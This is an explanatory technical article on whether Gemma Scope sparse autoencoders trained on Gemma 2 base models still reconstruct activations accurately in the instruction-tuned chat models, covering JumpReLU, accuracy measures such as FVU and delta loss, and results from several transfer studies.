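# Using base-model sparse autoencoders on instruction-tuned Gemma models

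## Gemma models, sparse autoencoders and how their accuracy is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because people can often name what one of these directions represents, which is rarely true of the raw numbers inside the model. Google DeepMind has published hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of open language models. Nearly all of them learned their dictionaries from base models, which have only been pretrained on text. Most people use the chat models that Google made by training those base models further. Anyone who wants to look inside a Gemma 2 chat model therefore needs to know how well a dictionary from the base model still fits.

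### From base model to chat model

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. (Some tables list the smallest as 2.6B because they include its embedding parameters.) In *Gemma 2*, the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024) describes pretraining them on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), respectively, of mostly English web documents, code and science articles. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both are plausible text.

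Instruction tuning turns the base model into one that answers prompts. The team first trained each base model to imitate good responses to a large set of prompts, most of them generated by a larger model. The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, trained on preference data, scored the chat model's responses, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Finally, the team averaged the weights of several models produced this way. Google labels the base versions PT, for pretrained, and the chat versions IT, for instruction-tuned.

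Instruction tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture. A chat model has the same number of layers as its base model, and its internal vectors have the same length. A base-model SAE can therefore process them without an adapter, though this doesn't guarantee that it will reconstruct them accurately.

The chat model also takes its input in a fixed format, which Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* sets out. The user's turn starts with a special token, the word "user" and a line break, followed by the user's question, and ends with a second special token and another line break. The opening token then appears again, followed by the word "model", and the chat model writes its answer from there. There is no system role, only user and model, so a developer must put instructions such as "talk like a pirate" in the user's first turn. The special tokens are reserved entries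 in the vocabulary that seldom if ever appear in ordinary web text, so an SAE trained on ordinary text has had little or no training on them.

### What an SAE takes as input

Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network (MLP) to process each token separately, and adds the results to this vector. The 2B model has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, the 9B model has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584, and the 27B model has 46 layers and vectors of 4,608. Below, "activation" means the vector at one layer for one token, taken from the residual stream unless the text names another site.

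The 2,304 numbers are hard to interpret one by one because a single number tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. According to the hypothesis, these directions can overlap because only a few concepts are active on any one token. If the hypothesis is right, interpreting the numbers requires finding the directions. It is still only a hypothesis, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that a sparse and faithful decomposition would be useful even if it were false.

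### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

An SAE consists of two equations. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x has n numbers (2,304 for the 2B model) and f(x) has M numbers, with M much larger than n. The matrix W_enc and the vector b_enc are the encoder's weights and biases. The function σ makes most of the M results zero and none negative. Each column of W_dec is a direction dᵢ in the model's activation space, and b_dec is a constant offset. The reconstruction is x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly every f is zero. A latent is one entry in this dictionary. It consists of the rule for when fᵢ is above zero and the direction dᵢ that is added to the reconstruction when it is.

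Training needs some pressure to keep the list short, or the SAE could use all its latents on every token and explain nothing. Early SAEs took σ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent strengths, weighted by the constant λ. Halving every latent strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the output, so trainers fix the length of each dᵢ at 1.

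A worse fault of the L1 penalty is that it penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a single latent whose correct strength is 1 and a λ of 1. Training minimises (1 − f)² + f, where f is the latent's strength, and the minimum is at f = ½. The SAE therefore outputs half the correct value, even though it could have reconstructed the input perfectly. They call this effect shrinkage.

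The SAEs that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 use a different rule, JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, adapted for the purpose. Let z be the encoder's raw value for one latent, before σ acts on it. Then

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where θ is a positive threshold that training sets separately for each latent. Above the threshold the value passes through unchanged. The penalty becomes λ‖f(x)‖₀, which is λ times the number of latents that fire, whatever their strength. This L0 penalty removes the incentive to shrink, but it is awkward to train. A tiny change in θ usually alters neither the reconstruction nor the count, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal about where the threshold should go. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues get round this by estimating the gradient of the average loss from the raw values that happen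 to land in a narrow window around θ.

In a small example of how the parts work together, activations have three numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1, 0). The encoder uses the same three directions, the biases are zero, and the thresholds are 1, 1 and 4.5. The input is x = (2, 4, 3).

- The raw values are 2 for the first latent, 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 for the second, and 4 for the third.
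- The third falls below its threshold of 4.5, so f(x) = (2, 4.8, 0).
- The reconstruction is 2d₁ + 4.8d₂ = (2, 2.88, 3.84).
- The error is (0, 1.12, −0.84), and its squared length is 1.96.

With a plain ReLU, the third latent would also have fired. Its direction overlaps with d₂, so the reconstruction would have included some of the same content twice, giving (2, 6.88, 3.84) and a squared error of 9. A ReLU SAE could keep the third latent at zero with an encoder bias of −4.5, but on a token where the raw value is 6, that bias would reduce it to 1.5.

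### Measuring accuracy

The first figure to check is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token (2 in the example), because accuracy figures mean little without it. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes a baseline from principal component analysis, a standard method that re-describes data along its directions of greatest variance. This baseline reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of entries in the activation vector, so it does not provide a short description.

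The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. If the mean in the example were zero and the token were typical, FVU would be 1.96 ÷ 29, or about 0.07, and explained variance about 93%.

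FVU takes no account of what the model does with the activation. To test that, researchers splice the SAE into the model: they run the model up to the chosen layer, swap the activation for its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from there. They then compare next-token prediction loss (cross-entropy, in nats) with and without the swap. Write CE(original) for the loss of the untouched model, CE(SAE) for the loss after splicing, and CE(zero) for the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. Then

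delta loss = CE(SAE) − CE(original)

loss recovered = 1 − [CE(SAE) − CE(original)] ÷ [CE(zero) − CE(original)]

*Aligned Training* (2026), which tests SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, reports the second quantity under the name recovered cross-entropy.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained an SAE on a middle layer of Mistral-7B, another open base model, and tested it on that same model. The loss was 1.51 for the untouched model, 1.63 for the spliced model and 10.37 for the model with zeros. Delta loss is therefore 0.12, which means that the probability of the correct next token fell by about 11% on (geometric) average. Zeroing adds 8.86 to the loss, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.12 ÷ 8.86, or nearly 99%. Delta loss is the more informative measure, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a delta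 loss of half a nat, a serious degradation, would leave loss recovered above 94%.

Both loss measures also depend on the text used to compute them. Instruction tuning does not train a chat model to predict what users will type, so its loss on user prompts is hard to interpret. When Kissane and colleagues spliced a chat SAE into Mistral's chat model on user prompts, the loss fell by 0.08, which gives a loss recovered of 100.9%.

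### When squared error and prediction disagree

That same Mistral base SAE explained only 68% of the variance, yet the model predicted almost as well as before. An SAE can also leave little variance unexplained and still make predictions noticeably worse, especially in the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of Gemma 2. FVU was roughly equal across the three, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because the residual stream is a bottleneck, since everything the earlier layers pass on to the later ones goes through it. One MLP's output is usually a small part of that total, so even a proportionally large error in it is a small error in what the later layers receive, whereas an error in the stream itself reaches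 them at full size.

A more general reason is that squared error weighs a direction by how much the activation varies along it, while later layers may depend heavily on a direction with very little variance. If a component of length 0.5 in the example above determined whether the next word was "not", losing it entirely would add only 0.25 to a total of 29, less than 1% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme form of this. In many models, a handful of tokens have enormous activations that put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the rest badly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Gemma 2, the dominant direction held 78% of the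 variance in the 2B model and 70% in the 9B model, enough to make FVU outside it 4.5 and 3.3 times the reported figure, respectively. Google DeepMind's released Gemma 2 SAEs are largely unaffected, however. Delisle and Tan found that their FVU outside the dominant direction was only a few per cent higher than their total FVU. One likely reason is that Lieberum and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-sequence token, where these outliers often occur, from the training data.

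None of these scores establishes that the latents mean anything. *Jumping Ahead* tested that separately. Five people looked at text on which particular latents of Gemma 2 9B SAEs fired and judged whether each latent had one main meaning. A language model also wrote explanations of latents and tried to predict their activations from those explanations. A randomly initialised SAE did markedly worse on this automated test, though it still scored above zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on prediction loss, and sometimes beat them. A low delta loss shows that the SAE preserves what the model needs, but other evidence is needed to show that a person can interpret the latents.

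### What Gemma Scope contains

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, on 31 July, and the paper followed in August. Layer numbers start at zero, and K stands for thousands of latents.

| Model | Sites and layers | Dictionary sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | Attention, MLP and residual stream at all 26 layers | 16K and 65K, with residual-stream SAEs of up to 1 million at selected layers |
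| 9B base | Attention, MLP and residual stream at all 42 layers | 16K and 131K, with residual-stream SAEs of up to 1 million at selected layers |
| 27B base | Residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131K |
| 9B chat | Residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16K and 131K |
| 2B chat and 27B chat | None | None |

The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different L0 at the same site. It has over 30 million latents in all, many of them probably near-duplicates. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text similar to the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and wrote about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations for one site at one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes.

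Lieberum and colleagues trained the 9B chat SAEs on the same pretraining documents as the base SAEs, not on conversations. They put the template's user prefix before each document and its model prefix after it, ran the chat model on the result, and trained on every position except the user prefix. Comparing a base SAE with one of these chat SAEs therefore tests the effect of changing the model while the text stays almost the same. The comparison gives little evidence about what an SAE would gain from training on real chats.

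Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the 2B chat model, which is small enough for most researchers to run. Kissane and colleagues had noted in July 2024 that training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so training a new suite for every fine-tuned model may be impractical. Google DeepMind later adopted a compromise for Gemma 3, the next generation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started each chat SAE from the matching base SAE and trained it further on the chat model's own responses. Gemma Scope did not do this for Gemma 2, so its users have to decide whether a fine-tuned model needs new SAEs or the base model's will do.

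## How well base dictionaries reconstruct Gemma 2 chat activations

Splicing a base SAE into a Gemma 2 chat model preserves most of the model's ability to predict the next token. The base SAE does less well on squared error, and how far it falls behind a chat SAE depends on how the chat SAE was trained. The main evidence is a test Lieberum and colleagues ran on the 9B model for the Gemma Scope release. Later measurements on the 2B model quantify the gap and suggest it is wider.

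### The Gemma Scope test

Kissane and colleagues reported in July 2024 that base SAEs usually work on chat models. To check this on Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues took a random sample of the supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier and larger model, and generated 1,024 responses with Gemma 2 9B chat at temperature 1.0. They then reconstructed the activations with base SAEs and with chat SAEs, and compared their delta loss and FVU. The comparison is limited to layers 9, 20 and 31, the only layers with chat SAEs.

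Lieberum and colleagues trained the base and chat SAEs on the same number of tokens, 4 billion for those with 16K latents and 8 billion for those with 131K. The text was also nearly the same, apart from the template prefixes around each of the chat SAEs' documents. They excluded the user prefix from training because its tokens are identical in every document and have much larger activations than other tokens.

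The chat SAEs therefore never learned from a chat model writing a response. If a direction is active only while the chat model composes a refusal or keeps to a format the user asked for, neither kind of SAE would have had much chance to learn it. Both would miss it, and the comparison would show no gap. The test also excluded multi-turn conversations. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that future work evaluate SAEs on those and on responses chosen to bring out particular behaviour.

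### Delta loss on responses and on user prompts

Lieberum and colleagues report that base SAEs raised the loss on the responses only slightly more than chat SAEs did. They base this description on plots of delta loss against L0 and give no numbers in the text.

Sampling at temperature 1.0 makes this a cleaner test than it may seem. Write p(t) for the probability that the untouched chat model gives to token t, and q(t) for the probability after splicing. If t is the token that actually comes next, the loss rises by ln p(t) − ln q(t). Since the tokens in a response are themselves draws from p, the expected rise is

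Σ p(t) ln [p(t) ÷ q(t)]

summed over all tokens t. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. So on these responses, delta loss measures how much the SAE changes the chat model's predictions, and apart from sampling noise it can't be negative.

Splicing in a base SAE can lower the chat model's average loss on user prompts because people wrote the tokens. Lieberum and colleagues were surprised to find that this sometimes happened, as it had in the Mistral test. Their explanation is that instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict user queries.

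A worse copy of the activation can give a better score. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, that the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that splicing in the SAE's reconstruction changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. On text sampled from the chat model, the expected loss rises by about 0.02. If users type the two tokens equally often, the expected loss on their text falls by about 0.07. The same distortion lowers the loss on user text only because the chat model was too confident about what users would type and the SAE happened to reduce that overconfidence. A low or negative delta loss on user prompts is therefore not evidence of a good reconstruction.

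### Squared error and the size of activations

FVU avoids this problem because it compares activations, regardless of who wrote the text. The base SAEs look weaker by this measure. Lieberum and colleagues found the base SAEs' FVU reasonable on the 9B responses, but the gap between base and chat SAEs was wider than for delta loss. They call the base SAEs "somewhat faithful" on this measure.

They also measured FVU on the 2B chat model and concluded that base SAEs transfer well there. This is weaker evidence than the 9B result because there was no 2B chat SAE to compare the base SAEs with, and the measurement covered only user prompts. Prompts tend to be short, and SAEs reconstruct the start of a text more accurately than the rest. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream reconstruction error in the middle layer of the 9B base model starts near zero, climbs quickly over the first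 few tokens and then levels off slowly. A low FVU on prompts may partly reflect this, and might not hold deep into a long answer.

A base SAE could do badly on chat activations simply because they differ in length from base activations. The thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE are fixed after training, so if every activation grew by some factor, latents that should stay at zero would start to fire. In the earlier three-latent example, the third latent had a raw value of 4 and a threshold of 4.5. Scaling the input up by 20% raises the raw value to 4.8, so the latent fires when it shouldn't.

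Lieberum and colleagues tried to improve reconstruction on 9B chat by rescaling its activations so that their expected length matched that of the pretraining activations. Each SAE's L0 fell, which suggests that the chat activations had been somewhat longer to begin with. But accuracy also fell, by very slightly more than the lower L0 would account for, so the extra latents had evidently been helping with reconstruction. Rescaling by a single factor therefore doesn't remove the difference in FVU between base and chat SAEs.

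### The reweighting hypothesis

Base SAEs trail further on FVU than on loss. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that this is because fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features that the base model already had, while also adding some new chat-specific features that matter less for predicting the next token.

In symbols, a chat activation would look like this:

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + n

Here the d's are directions the base model already used, the a's are their strengths, b is a constant, and n is the sum of whatever new features are active. Reweighting changes the a's, so some directions are active more often or more strongly than before, and others less. A base SAE can represent those changes because it has latents for the d's, but it has no latents for n, so n ends up in the reconstruction error. If n accounts for 5% of the variance, FVU rises by about 0.05, even if later layers barely use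 n. Delta loss rises only to the extent that losing n changes the predictions.

If the hypothesis is right, most of the extra error of a base SAE should lie along a limited number of directions, and a chat SAE should have latents for them. Deleting those directions from the chat model should barely change its next-token loss. Base latents should also keep their meanings in the chat model, even where they fire at different rates. The Gemma Scope test measured none of this. It found a wider gap on FVU than on loss, but that result prompted the hypothesis, so it can't also be used to test it. Later studies that follow individual latents from the base model to the chat model provide more direct evidence.

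At least one other account fits the same data. Fine-tuning might add few new features and instead slightly turn many old directions. If a direction turns by 15 degrees, a base latent can still capture about 97% of its length, but the part it misses amounts to nearly 7% of its squared length. If every direction turned this much and no other latents made up the difference, FVU would rise by almost 0.07 without any new features. Loss might barely change, because the base latents would still capture most of each direction. A researcher could keep the base dictionary and append some latents if fine-tuning adds new features, but would need to adjust the whole dictionary if it turns the old ones.

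Even if the hypothesis is right, a feature with little effect on next-token loss may still have a large effect on the chat model's behavior. Delta loss is an average over tokens, and many of the model's important behaviors depend on only a few of them. For instance, the first words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses a request. If splicing raised the loss on the first token of a 256-token response by 5 nats and didn't change the loss on the other 255, the average would rise by only 0.02 nats.

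### Web text on the 2B model

The Gemma Scope test changed both the model and the kind of text, because it took SAEs trained on a base model reading documents and applied them to a chat model on responses. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy measured the effect of changing only the model. They wanted to make Gemma 2 2B chat unable to answer questions about hazardous biology, which it answers better than the base model does, and they used base SAEs because no others existed. As a check, they spliced the SAE reconstruction into both models on the same 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. This raised the loss by 0.8631 in the base model and by 0.8860 in the chat model.

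The difference is 0.023 nats, less than 3% of the total. So on ordinary web text, moving a base SAE to the chat model added very little loss. These figures don't measure how it would do on conversations, since OpenWebText has no user turns, template tokens or model responses.

Both totals are high, however. A rise of 0.86 means that the probability of the correct next token fell by 58% on geometric average, and this was in the base model, on text much like the SAE's training data. Farrell and colleagues don't say which SAE gave these numbers, though their unlearning experiments on this model used one at layer 3 with 16K latents and an L0 of about 59. One possible cause is that Gemma Scope's SAEs weren't trained on the beginning-of-sequence token. Later tokens attend to it, so reconstructing it badly could worsen predictions throughout the text. If a fault like this causes most of the rise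 in both models, the two totals would be close almost regardless of how well the dictionary transfers.

The same study has better evidence that base latents keep their meaning in the chat model. Farrell and colleagues picked ten latents that fire often on text about bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia, and set each to a negative value whenever it fired. The chat model then got fewer of the hazardous questions right. When they kept the same triggers but pushed the activations along the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents, the unlearning was much weaker and the loss on web text rose more. The base dictionary's biology directions thus had a specific effect in the chat model, beyond that of a random disturbance.

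### Responses and harmful prompts on the 2B model

The fullest set of numbers for Gemma 2 2B chat comes from Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Before using base SAEs to study refusal, they tested them at layers 12 to 16. For comparison, they took the same SAEs and trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then spliced each version into the chat model on three kinds of text:

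- passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, with no chat template
- the chat model's own responses, 256 tokens long, to instructions from the Alpaca dataset
- harmful requests in the chat template

The table gives delta loss, calculated from the losses that Yeo and colleagues report. The unmodified chat model's loss was 2.859 on the Pile, 0.299 on its own responses and 5.646 on the harmful requests.

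| Layer | Pile, base SAE | Pile, fine-tuned SAE | Responses, base SAE | Responses, fine-tuned SAE | Harmful requests, base SAE | Harmful requests, fine-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.280 | 0.146 | 0.125 | 0.032 | −0.011 | 0.146 |
| 13 | 0.314 | 0.216 | 0.165 | 0.036 | −0.083 | 0.073 |
| 14 | 0.291 | 0.329 | 0.179 | 0.029 | −0.146 | 0.031 |
| 15 | 0.128 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.022 | −0.281 | −0.021 |
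| 16 | 0.194 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.028 | −0.063 | 0.062 |

On responses, the base SAEs raised the loss by 0.125 to 0.179. This lowered the probability of the correct token by 12% to 16%, so the chat model still worked but was noticeably worse. The fine-tuned SAEs raised the loss by about a fifth as much on average. Yeo and colleagues describe the fine-tuned SAEs' losses as only slightly lower, and the difference does look trivial in loss recovered, which was 0.98 or 0.99 for the base SAEs and 1.00 for the fine-tuned ones. They say the gap hardly matters for their purposes because they select latents from the prompt. It does matter for analysing what a chat model is doing while it answers, because the delta loss on responses differs fivefold.

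This seems to conflict with the Gemma Scope result, where base SAEs came close to chat SAEs. The two studies used different model sizes and layers, and they generated responses differently. Yeo and colleagues always chose the most probable token, which is one reason the unmodified model's loss is so low. But the most likely explanation is that the studies compared base SAEs with different kinds of chat SAEs. Lieberum's had never trained on a response, while Yeo's had trained on real conversations.

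The Pile columns support this reading. The Pile is ordinary text, so the fine-tuned SAEs can gain little there beyond a better fit to the chat model's weights. On average they removed about a quarter of the base SAEs' delta loss on the Pile, compared with about four fifths on responses. Most of the shortfall on responses therefore appears to come from the kind of text, and a smaller part from the change of model. However, the comparison includes no L0 for either version, and some of the gain may come from the extra training increasing the number of latents that fire.

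The oddity on user prompts also appears with the harmful requests, where splicing in a base SAE at layers 13 to 16 lowered the loss by as much as 0.281. (The drop at layer 12 is too small to rely on, and its reported loss recovered of 0.96 would imply a rise.) Without an SAE, the loss was 5.646, which means the chat model gave the user's actual next token a probability of about 0.35% on geometric average, compared with 74% for the tokens of its own responses. Predictions that poor leave plenty of room for a distortion to improve them by accident.

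The lower loss with base SAEs may not be entirely an accident, though. The fine-tuned SAEs lowered the loss at only one layer, by just 0.021. A base SAE tends to drop whatever it has no latents for, which should include some of what instruction tuning added. The spliced model may then predict user text a little more like the base model, which was trained only to predict text that people wrote. Nobody has tested this directly, but one way would be to compare the spliced chat model's predictions with the base model's, token by token.

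Yeo and colleagues also tested how well the SAEs reconstruct the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations largely stops a chat model from refusing. The cosine similarity between the original direction and its reconstruction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.86 for the base SAE and 0.98 for the fine-tuned one. In terms of squared length, about 26% of the base SAE's reconstruction is perpendicular to the original direction, compared with 4% for the fine-tuned SAE's. The base SAE therefore distorts a direction central to chat behaviour even though the average loss changes only modestly. This is consistent with the idea that next-token loss understates what base SAEs miss, but it doesn't show whether the missing part is a new feature or an existing one whose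 direction has changed.

### How researchers have relied on these results

The evaluations that McDougall and colleagues published with Gemma Scope 2 include no test of base SAEs on Gemma 3 chat models. Such a test would be straightforward because the release has matching base and chat SAEs.

Researchers have continued to apply base SAEs to Gemma 2 chat models, sometimes in conditions far from any in which reconstruction has been measured. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for latents that predict harmful or harmless responses in three chat models and eight languages. They trained their own SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma 2 9B chat, they used Gemma Scope at all 42 layers, which only the base SAEs cover. The directions for safety and for the language of the prompt overlapped most in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but stayed largely separate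 in every layer of Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar interpret this as a difference in how the models organise safety.

That may be right, but Gemma was also the only one of the three models whose SAEs came from a base model, so the dictionaries could account for part of the contrast. The choice of languages adds to the doubt. Lieberum and colleagues tested base SAEs on different parts of the Pile and found the highest delta loss on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. Upadhyaya and Sikdar read each activation at the last token of the prompt, which in Gemma's format is part of the template, not the user's question. The Gemma Scope test averaged over whole prompts and responses, so it doesn't measure how accurate a base SAE is at that position.

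## Where transfer fails and what fine-tuning the dictionary repairs

The July 2024 study behind the claim that base SAEs usually transfer also found that they fail outright on the 2B model of the first Gemma generation (Gemma 1 below). Kissane and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs, one on the base model and one on the chat model, for Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 1. They trained all the SAEs on the Pile, using residual stream activations from near the middle of each model (layer 16 in Mistral, 13 in Qwen and 9 in Gemma 1).

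### Two successes and a failure

The main test used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile with no chat template, so it tested a change of model without a change in the kind of text. Kissane and colleagues excluded a small number of tokens whose activations had extremely large norms, and these tokens matter a good deal.

| Model | SAE trained on | L0 | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
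|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Mistral chat | Base | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen chat | Chat | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen chat | Base | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 1 chat | Chat | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 1 chat | Base | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.3% | −1499% |
| Gemma 1 base | Base | 39 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 95.6% | 77.6% |
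| Gemma 1 base | Chat | 6,928 | 2.11 | 98.30 | −832% | −266,213% |

On Mistral, the base SAE raises the loss by only 0.02 nats more than the chat SAE does, though it fires more latents and explains less of the variance. Gemma 2 also shows a small gap in loss between the two SAEs and a larger one in squared error. On Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, the loss rose from 0.16 to 0.49 with the base SAE and to 0.46 with the chat SAE. Both increases are much larger than on the Pile, so the kind of text mattered more than whether the SAE came from the base model or the chat model.

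On Qwen, the base SAE achieves a lower loss than the chat SAE with fewer latents, but it explains 17 points less variance. The chat model didn't generate the text in the Pile, so errors in the SAE's reconstruction can lower the loss there by accident, as they can on user prompts. Qwen's chat model has a higher loss on the Pile than its base model (2.99 against 2.29), so there is room for this kind of improvement.

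Nothing like that can rescue the Gemma 1 result. Zeroing the activation gives a loss of 12.45, so

loss recovered = 1 − (10.12 − 3.13) ÷ (12.45 − 3.13) = 1 − 6.99 ÷ 9.32 ≈ 0.25

A model that gives every token in Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 the same probability has a loss of ln(256,000), or 12.45, so the spliced chat model is only somewhat better than uniform guessing. An explained variance of −1499% means an FVU of about 16, whereas always predicting the mean would give an FVU of 1. On the chat model's own responses, the base SAE did even worse, raising the loss from 0.32 to 19.45.

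Transfer is even worse in the reverse direction. When the chat SAE was applied to the base model, more than a fifth of its 32,768 latents fired on an average token, and the loss reached 98.30. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45, so the spliced model must have assigned high probability to wrong tokens.

### The size of the weight change

Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to instruction tuning. They report a comparison by Tom Lieberum in which the weights of Gemma 1's base and chat models differed far more than those of other base models and their fine-tuned versions. Such a large difference in weights might cause the chat model to produce quite different activations from the base model's on the same text.

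This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation that includes only one failure. Nobody fine-tuned one base model by different amounts and tested when its SAE stopped working. That experiment would also show whether transfer worsens gradually or fails abruptly at some point.

Results from pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, suggest that the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's SAEs on pruned versions of the models they were trained on. One pruning method removed the smallest weights. The other, Wanda, also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are, so it keeps small weights that carry strong signals. For a given number of deleted weights, removing the smallest ones produces the smallest total squared change, yet it damaged the SAEs' fit more than Wanda did. With 30% of Gemma 2's weights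 removed, FVU rose from 0.267 to 0.369 under the first method, but only to 0.283 under Wanda.

Pruning half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda raised FVU from 0.011 to 0.024. These low scores probably understate the SAEs' reconstruction error, since Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside the dominant direction is typically about 2.1 times the total in Gemma Scope 2. The comparison between pruning methods is still evidence against predicting transfer from weight distance alone, because a large weight change can leave the activations almost unchanged and a smaller one can disturb them.

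### Whether similar activations predict transfer

A more direct approach is to compare the activations themselves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea did this for two models that others had fine-tuned: a version of Gemma 1 2B tuned to write Python code, and MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics. They ran each model and its base on the base SAE's training text and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at every token.

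The mean cosine similarity was 0.67 for the Gemma pair, an angle of about 48 degrees, and 0.96 for the Mistral pair, an angle of about 15 degrees. At 48 degrees, more than half of one activation's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Because cosine similarity ignores length, the Gemma figure reflects a change in the activations' direction, not their length.

The SAEs performed as one would expect from these figures. For Mistral, delta loss was 0.15 on the base model and 0.16 on MetaMath, while explained variance fell from 68% to 58%. For Gemma, delta loss rose from 0.51 on the base model to 4.21 on the Python model, and explained variance fell from 97% to −1027%. Even so, Kutsyk and colleagues found that some latents kept much of their firing pattern in the Python model.

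Python training may have had little to do with the Gemma failure. The Python model was tuned from Gemma 1's chat model, on which a base SAE had already failed. Kissane and colleagues measured a delta loss of 6.99 on the chat model, which is larger than 4.21, though they used a different SAE at a different layer. In a comment on the study, a former Google employee guessed that the base model and the Python model had each been trained to imitate a different larger model (distillation). Since the Python model came from the chat model, any such difference more likely lies between the base and chat models. This guess could explain why the activations are so far apart.

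Two pairs can't establish that similarity predicts transfer, particularly when they differ in model family, SAE, layer and subject matter. Kutsyk and colleagues call the link an "unproven heuristic". If fine-tuning barely changes the activations, the SAE receives almost the same input and must do almost as well. But lower similarity doesn't have to mean worse transfer. For example, if d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular dictionary directions, a base activation of 4d₁ + 2d₂ and a chat activation of 2d₁ + 4d₂ have a cosine similarity of only 0.8, yet an SAE with a latent for each direction can reconstruct both perfectly.

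*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in practice. It compared base and chat activations on the same web text in six models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.9 on 12.7% to 17.1% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the base SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations, so the SAE was reconstructing at least some of what had changed.

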